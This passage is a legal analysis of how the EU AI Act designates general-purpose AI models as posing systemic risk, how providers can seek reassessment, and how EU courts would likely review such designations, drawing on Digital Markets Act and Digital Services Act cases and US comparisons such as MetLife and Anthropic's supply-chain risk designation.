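If a designated model falls behind the frontier, its developer should have a good reason to request reassessment, because the standard for high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier. The designation does not end automatically.

Model A from the benchmark example passed the cut-off based on GPT-4o but would miss the one based on o1-preview, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-4o. A model could therefore drop out of the top group before its provider was allowed to ask for reassessment.

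The Commission could still refuse, because a model that helped users break into computer systems in October can do the same in April, even if newer models do it better. But the Act's definition favours the provider, because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider's case is weaker if the model has gained users in the meantime, and weakest if the Commission designated it mainly for its reach. Later training can also undermine the request, since the Commission treats an updated version as the same model.

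### Models with no way out

Only designation on the criteria comes with a right to request reassessment.

| How the model entered the class | Way out under Article 52 |
|---|---|
| It passed 10^25 FLOP and the provider notified it | A rebuttal sent with the notification, but none later |
| The Commission designated it as unreported, under Article 52(1) | None |
| The Commission designated it on the criteria, under Article 52(4) | Reassessment, after six months at the earliest |

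Meta's Llama 3.1 405B already missed the GPT-4o cut-off in the benchmark study, but however outdated it becomes, it will stay above the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Without a designation, Meta can't ask the Commission for a reassessment. The simplest solution for such models would be a delegated act raising the threshold. If it were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to Llama 3.1 405B.

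Excluding models designated under Article 52(1) from reassessment has some logic. Reassessment uses the Annex XIII criteria, which the Commission need not have applied to an unreported model. Legislators may also have seen little reason to help a provider that hid its model. But the model could stay in the systemic-risk class indefinitely, however outdated it became. The Act's wording also allows the Commission to use Article 52(1) against a provider that had no duty to notify.

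Such a provider could ask the Commission to withdraw the designation voluntarily. EU courts have accepted that substantial new facts can justify a request to re-examine a final decision, and being far behind the frontier should count as such a fact. If the provider did nothing wrong, the Commission could avoid the problem by designating the model under Article 52(4) instead, which would let the provider request reassessment later.

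## How courts review designations

As of early December 2026, no dispute over an AI Act classification appears to have reached a court. The Commission has not announced that it has designated a model or rejected a rebuttal, so providers have had little to contest. The best guide to how a court would rule is the challenges to designations under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The General Court, the EU's lower court for disputes with the Commission, decided five of them between July 2024 and July 2026, and the Commission lost on only one service.

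To see what these cases could mean for AI, suppose the Commission designates the model that took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It does so under Annex XIII on 1 October 2027, mainly because the model scores above a cut-off on benchmarks that the Commission chose.

### Bringing a case

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it. The company must show that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, broke EU law in some other way, or misused its power. The company has two months from notification to file, plus ten days for distance under the court's rules, so the developer would have until mid-December 2027. After that, it can only request a reassessment.

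The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. According to the European Union's press release on one of the cases, the same limit of two months and ten days applies to an appeal.

The General Court can annul a designation or leave it standing, but it cannot decide for itself whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. An annulled designation counts as never having existed, and the Commission may designate the model again if it corrects the error. The court has more power over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase under Article 101 of the AI Act according to its own view of the case.

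When a model enters the systemic-risk class by passing 10^25 FLOP, there is no designation for a court to annul. If the Commission rejects the provider's rebuttal, the provider can challenge that rejection. A provider that sent no rebuttal may not get a judge to review the classification until the Commission fines it.

The courts also refuse to review classifications that have no legal effect. In September 2023 the Commission classified Apple's iMessage as a type of messaging service that the Digital Markets Act covers, but the following February it decided not to designate it. Apple sued over the classification. In July 2026 the General Court declined to review it because the classification alone did not change Apple's legal position, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital services* (2026). The courts would probably also decline to review a letter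 in which the AI Office only expresses the view that a model has systemic risk.

Designating an unreported model under Article 52(1) may only confirm the status it already has, but the finding that the provider broke its duty to notify should be enough for a court to hear the case.

A provider can continue to challenge a designation in court after its model has left the class. The Commission took Facebook Marketplace off its list in April 2025, but in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) the General Court still ruled on the original designation. Meta had had to comply since March 2024, and removal from the list applied only to the future, whereas annulment is retroactive and can support a claim for damages. An AI developer would have the same interest in a ruling if the Commission had fined it for neglecting its duties while its model was in the class.

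### Who else could sue

Anyone other than the company the decision is addressed to can normally challenge it only if it concerns them directly and individually. Since *Plaumann* (1963), the Court of Justice has interpreted "individually" very narrowly. The decision must affect the challenger because of something that distinguishes them from everyone else, much as the decision singles out the company it names. A start-up that builds products on the designated model would probably fail this test, since thousands of others are in the same position.

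Member states, the European Parliament and the Council do not have to show any such interest. France could challenge the designation of a model from Mistral, for example, even if Mistral did not sue.

Third parties can intervene in an existing case. In *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026), before the General Court of the European Union, the Free Software Foundation Europe and the Coalition for App Fairness, a trade group, intervened on the Commission's side. France, Germany, the Parliament and the Council also took part. A nonprofit that tests AI models could try to intervene too, but it would have to show an interest in the result.

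Challenging a failure to designate is more difficult. LexBlog's *When the rubber hits the digital road* (2025) reports that companies have challenged some of the Commission's decisions not to designate under the Digital Markets Act. One of them, the browser company Opera, sued after the Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate Microsoft's browser, Edge. Under the AI Act, the Commission can leave a model undesignated without adopting a decision, so a challenger may have no decision to contest.

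EU law has a separate remedy for inaction, in Article 265 of the same treaty. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the applicant has two more months to sue. The action succeeds only if the institution had a duty to act, and Article 52 of the AI Act provides only that the Commission "may" designate. Private applicants can sue only over the failure to adopt an act that would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually, which is a further obstacle for a company that wants its rival designated.

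The missing public list offers a stronger basis for a lawsuit, because Article 52(6) requires publication with the word "shall". Parliament or a member state could call on the Commission to publish the list, then sue if it didn't. Sweden won a case of this kind in 2015, after the Commission failed to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The law in that case set a deadline of December 2013. Article 52(6) has no deadline, so a court would first have to decide how long the Commission could reasonably take.

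### The duties continue during the case

Challenging a designation in court does not suspend it. The president of the court can suspend it if the applicant has an arguable case, would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and has interests that outweigh the opposing interests.

After the Commission designated Amazon's online store as a very large platform in April 2023, the company asked the General Court to suspend two of its duties under the Digital Services Act. In September 2023 the court's president granted a short-lived suspension of one, the duty to publish a searchable archive of advertisements, which Amazon said would reveal confidential information to competitors.

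The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the order, finding that the Commission had not had a proper chance to answer Amazon's arguments. He then weighed the case himself and accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm. But he gave more weight to the legislators' aims, which a suspension could have delayed for years.

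ByteDance failed at an earlier stage. It feared having to disclose sensitive information about how it profiles users, but in February 2024 the president found that it had not shown a real risk of serious and irreparable harm.

An AI developer would probably do no better than either company. Most of the duties in Article 55 cost money, and courts rarely treat a financial loss as irreparable, because a company can claim it back. The developer gives its risk assessments and incident reports to the AI Office in confidence, so its secrets are also safer than Amazon's were. The Commission could also cite public safety. The developer would have a stronger case against an order to withdraw its model from the market, since customers who leave may not return, but it would have to challenge that order separately from the designation.

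Without a suspension, the speed of the court matters a great deal.

| Company | Designation | Judgment of the General Court | Time between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (TikTok) | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 months | Upheld |
| Zalando | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 months | Upheld |
| Amazon | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 months | Upheld |
| Meta (Messenger, Marketplace) | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 months | Marketplace annulled, Messenger upheld |
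| Apple (App Store, iOS) | September 2023 | July 2026 | 34 months | Upheld |

ByteDance's case moved so much faster because the court granted its request for an expedited procedure, as *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) records. An AI developer should ask for the same, because after 33 months its model would very probably be obsolete, and winning would mainly help it get a fine cancelled or prevent the same error next time.

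### How closely judges look at technical evidence

Whether a model matches the most advanced ones is a complex technical question. EU judges review the Commission's answer to such questions for manifest error rather than deciding them afresh. In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion.

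A dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment, is an example from outside digital law. The Commission had classified some powders containing it as suspected carcinogens, relying on a scientific committee's opinion. To calculate how full rats' lungs became in an important experiment, the committee had used the density of single particles, although the particles clump together and the clumps take up more room. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the committee had left out relevant factors. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025 but held that the General Court had gone too far into the science.

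A benchmark score could have a similar flaw. Suppose our developer shows that some test questions accidentally leaked into its training data and inflated its model's score. If the Commission ignored this relevant evidence, the judges could annul the designation for that reason alone, without deciding which benchmarks are best.

The developer would probably lose if it argued only that other benchmarks would have been fairer, because courts leave the choice among reasonable tests to the Commission.

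In ByteDance's case, the General Court applied the rule that an error leads to annulment only if it could have decisively affected the outcome. If the Commission got an AI model's parameter count wrong but designated the model mainly because of its capabilities, the error would not lead to annulment.

### How strong a rebuttal must be

ByteDance met the numerical thresholds for a gatekeeper but argued that it should not be designated, because most of its market value came from its business in China and TikTok was a challenger to Meta's services with no entrenched position of its own. The General Court rejected both arguments in July 2024. It accepted that ByteDance's worldwide value showed its financial strength, and found that TikTok had grown very quickly and already had about half as many EU users as Facebook or Instagram.

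The court also held that a company's rebuttal must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt.

The General Court applied this strictly when Meta tried to keep Messenger off the list. Meta argued that Messenger carried at most 5% of communications between businesses and consumers, far less than telephone and email, but it had not explained why the competition-law method behind that figure was relevant. It also cited a finding that 73% of people use more than one messaging service, but this covered only Germany in 2021. The court found neither argument sufficient and refused to consider a document that Meta had not given the Commission before the decision.

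ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026, according to the court's notice, *Hearing* (2026). The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026) reports that the case went to the Grand Chamber, a panel for important cases. ByteDance's lawyers argued that the Commission uses the presumptions so aggressively that they catch fast-growing challengers as well as established giants. The Commission replied that TikTok's growth was the reason to act early, Courthouse News reports.

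On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the General Court's standard but reworded it. The arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". ByteDance had wanted doubts to be enough. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the judges, who do not appear to have ruled yet.

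Biondi also thought that the Commission must open a market investigation before rejecting arguments that meet this standard. Under the Digital Markets Act, the high standard therefore determines only whether the Commission must investigate further. The AI Act has no such second stage, so if the Commission applies the same standard to rebuttals, as its guidelines suggest, it will reject a provider's plausible but imperfect case without investigating further.

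AI providers have a good argument that ByteDance did not have. The General Court based its standard on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" because the legislators had chosen them. In the AI Act, the legislators used only "exceptionally", and the Commission added "manifestly" in its guidelines. A provider whose rebuttal fails could argue that the Commission has raised the standard of proof without the legislators' consent. The Commission could answer that Article 52 puts the burden on the provider and requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments. A court might well accept a demanding standard on that basis, though perhaps not one as demanding as ByteDance had to meet.

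The model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, so none of this applies to it directly. There is no presumption to rebut, and the Commission bears the burden of proof. The ban on new evidence may not apply either. Schrepel notes that in competition cases, where the authority also bears the burden of proof, companies may present new evidence to the General Court. If the same holds here, the developer could submit test results that were not ready when it replied to the Commission, but they would still have to concern the model as it was on the day of the decision.

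### The decision that the Commission lost

Facebook Marketplace lets people advertise goods for sale. The Digital Markets Act could cover it only if businesses used it to sell to consumers, but Meta did not officially identify business sellers. The Commission therefore used a substitute measure from Meta's internal records. It counted as a business user anyone who posted at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80% in the same category. By this measure, Marketplace had more than 100,000 business users in each year from 2020 to 2022.

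On 31 July 2023 Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in each category, and to five for vehicles and property. The Commission's measure of a business user was 28 listings in one category, so by that measure Marketplace no longer had any. Meta told the Commission about the change before and after making it, but the Commission still designated Marketplace on 5 September. It relied on data from the three previous years and described the limits as something Meta was still introducing. It added that people who stayed within them could still be businesses "depending on the factual circumstances".

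The General Court annulled this part of the decision for two reasons. First, although the three-year period applies to the user thresholds, the Commission had to classify Marketplace based on the facts on the day of the decision. The Commission gave up its contrary position at the hearing. Second, the court found the Commission's reasons too vague for Meta to understand or for judges to review. The Commission argued in court that 20 listings a month still allowed 240 a year, but this argument came too late because it was not in the decision.

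Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) calls the ruling the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026) reports that the Commission played down the ruling's importance because Marketplace was no longer on the list of designated services.

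For AI, this may be the most important of the five cases, because better models can be released while the Commission is preparing a designation. Suppose the Commission compares our developer's model with the leading models of August 2027. In September a rival releases a far better one, which raises the cut-off under the Commission's own formula above the score of our developer's model. If the Commission still designates the model on 1 October using the August figures, it repeats the Marketplace error. It could avoid this by updating the comparison or by explaining why the model is still equivalent to the most advanced ones.

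The ruling also makes it risky for the Commission to rely on a single number. Once the Commission had chosen a measure for business sellers, it could not ignore the result of that measure after the change. A designation based on several kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks, the model's autonomy and how people use it, would be less vulnerable if one of them changed.

### User counts and the choice of method

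The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own goods and lets other sellers use its site. Only the second activity makes it a platform under the Digital Services Act. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users and designated Zalando in April 2023 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Zalando had estimated about 31 million, below the threshold of 45 million, based on other sellers' share of sales.

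The General Court sided with the Commission. Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could count all of its users, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*. Zalando said it would appeal.

The same reasoning could apply when the Commission counts an AI provider's users under Annex XIII. If a company offers several models in one app and keeps no record of who uses which, the Commission could count all the app's users for each model. Similarly, a developer that disputes a benchmark score but has not run the test itself will have trouble showing that the Commission's result is wrong.

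Zalando also argued that the rules were too vague. Courthouse News reports that the judges accepted some uncertainty in the idea of an active user because it has to work for social networks as well as shops. They also considered a simple user threshold reasonable, given the risks that very large platforms can create. This reasoning would help the Commission defend the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which is also simple. It would help less with a designation under the unweighted criteria of Annex XIII, because a developer cannot calculate whether its model is "equivalent" to the most advanced ones, whereas a shop can at least roughly count its visitors. In such a case, the Commission would have to rely more on the quality of its reasons.

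In September 2025, a week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's supervision fees for 2023, which both companies had challenged. Large platforms pay these fees annually, and the amount depends partly on their number of users. The court annulled the decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions themselves, when the Digital Services Act required a delegated act. The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay, and it left the fees in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

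Zalando's designation survived without a delegated act on counting because, for designations, the Commission "may" adopt a counting method by delegated act but does not have to.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act says the Commission "shall" use delegated acts to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary, whereas Article 52(4) only empowers it to specify the criteria in Annex XIII. If the Commission published a benchmark formula in its guidelines and then designated every model above the cut-off, a developer could argue that this was a new threshold, which only a delegated act could introduce. Keeping the tests in guidelines would be quicker, but it would risk this challenge.

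The Commission has a good defence if it uses the formula only as evidence. Annex XIII already mentions benchmarks, so the Commission needs no new legal act to consider a test result in an individual case. It would have to show that it also considered the other criteria and was willing to depart from the formula's result. A designation based on the score alone would be much harder to defend.

### Attacking the law itself

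A company can also argue that the rule behind its designation is invalid. Amazon did so in its main case, arguing that online shops do not pose systemic risks and that the extra duties violated rights including its freedom to conduct a business, its right to property and its right to equal treatment.

The General Court dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025. It found that legislators had not made a manifest error in deciding that online shops with more than 45 million users can pose systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal products. It accepted that the duties could be costly and require complex technical solutions, but considered the burden justified by the aim of protecting consumers. Amazon said it would appeal.

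A challenge to the 10^25 threshold would probably fail for the same reason. Legislators have wide discretion in technical fields, and computation was a reasonable measure when they chose it. The best argument would be that the threshold has since become outdated, but the Act lets the Commission update it and lets providers rebut the presumption, and a court could consider that enough protection. Our developer could not use this argument because the Commission did not designate its model under the threshold.

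Apple challenged one of the duties that follow from designation, a requirement to let other companies' products work with iOS. The General Court refused to consider the challenge because the Commission had based the designation on the rules about who is a gatekeeper, and the duty followed from a different article. Apple objected that it could then challenge the duty only after being found in breach of it, but the court did not accept that this denied Apple effective judicial protection.

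By the same logic, an AI developer contesting its designation could not use that case to challenge a duty such as reporting serious incidents, because that duty is in Article 55 and the designation rests on Articles 51 and 52. Amazon's approach is safer because Amazon challenged the rule that decides which platforms are covered and cited the burden of the duties as an argument against it.

Apple also argued that its five app stores, for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions, were separate services, and that only the one for phones reached the thresholds. The court held that they formed a single service because they all connect developers with users. AI providers may have similar disputes about whether a new version counts as a separate model. The Apple ruling supports looking at what the versions have in common, though the Commission's test for models is more technical and depends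 on whether they share a pre-training run.

### Two American comparisons

The best-known American case about a systemic-risk designation is MetLife's, which the insurer won before a federal judge in March 2016. The Financial Stability Oversight Council had said in its guidance that it would consider how likely a company was to get into financial trouble. With MetLife, it assumed the company would get into trouble and looked only at the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. The judge also faulted the council for not properly estimating the losses other companies would suffer and for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018, under a new president.

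The first of these grounds could also work in the EU. EU courts hold that an institution that publishes guidelines limits its own discretion and needs good reasons to depart from them. If the Commission designated ESM3, for instance, it would have to explain how the designation fits the language requirement in its guidelines. The argument about cost is weaker, because Annex XIII does not mention the provider's costs. A developer could raise it under the general principle that EU measures must be proportionate, but Amazon's defeat suggests that ordinary compliance costs would not be enough.

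In 2026 American courts also ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. This was a procurement and security measure. Unlike a systemic-risk designation, it did not classify any model by its capabilities or impose duties to test models or report incidents. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

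Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

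The nearest EU equivalent to the retaliation argument is misuse of powers. A developer would have to show, with objective and consistent evidence, that the Commission designated its model mainly for some other purpose, such as punishing the company for criticising the AI Act. Such claims rarely succeed. An American company might also allege discrimination, but the claim would be weaker if the Commission had treated non-American companies similarly. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that nearly half of the companies designated under that law are not American. The first company designated under the AI Act would have no earlier designations to compare with its own. It would have to find an equally capable model that the Commission had not designated and show that the two were comparable. Meta tried this with Messenger by pointing to Gmail and Outlook, which the Commission had not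 designated. It lost because it compared only user numbers and ignored the circumstances in which the services operated.
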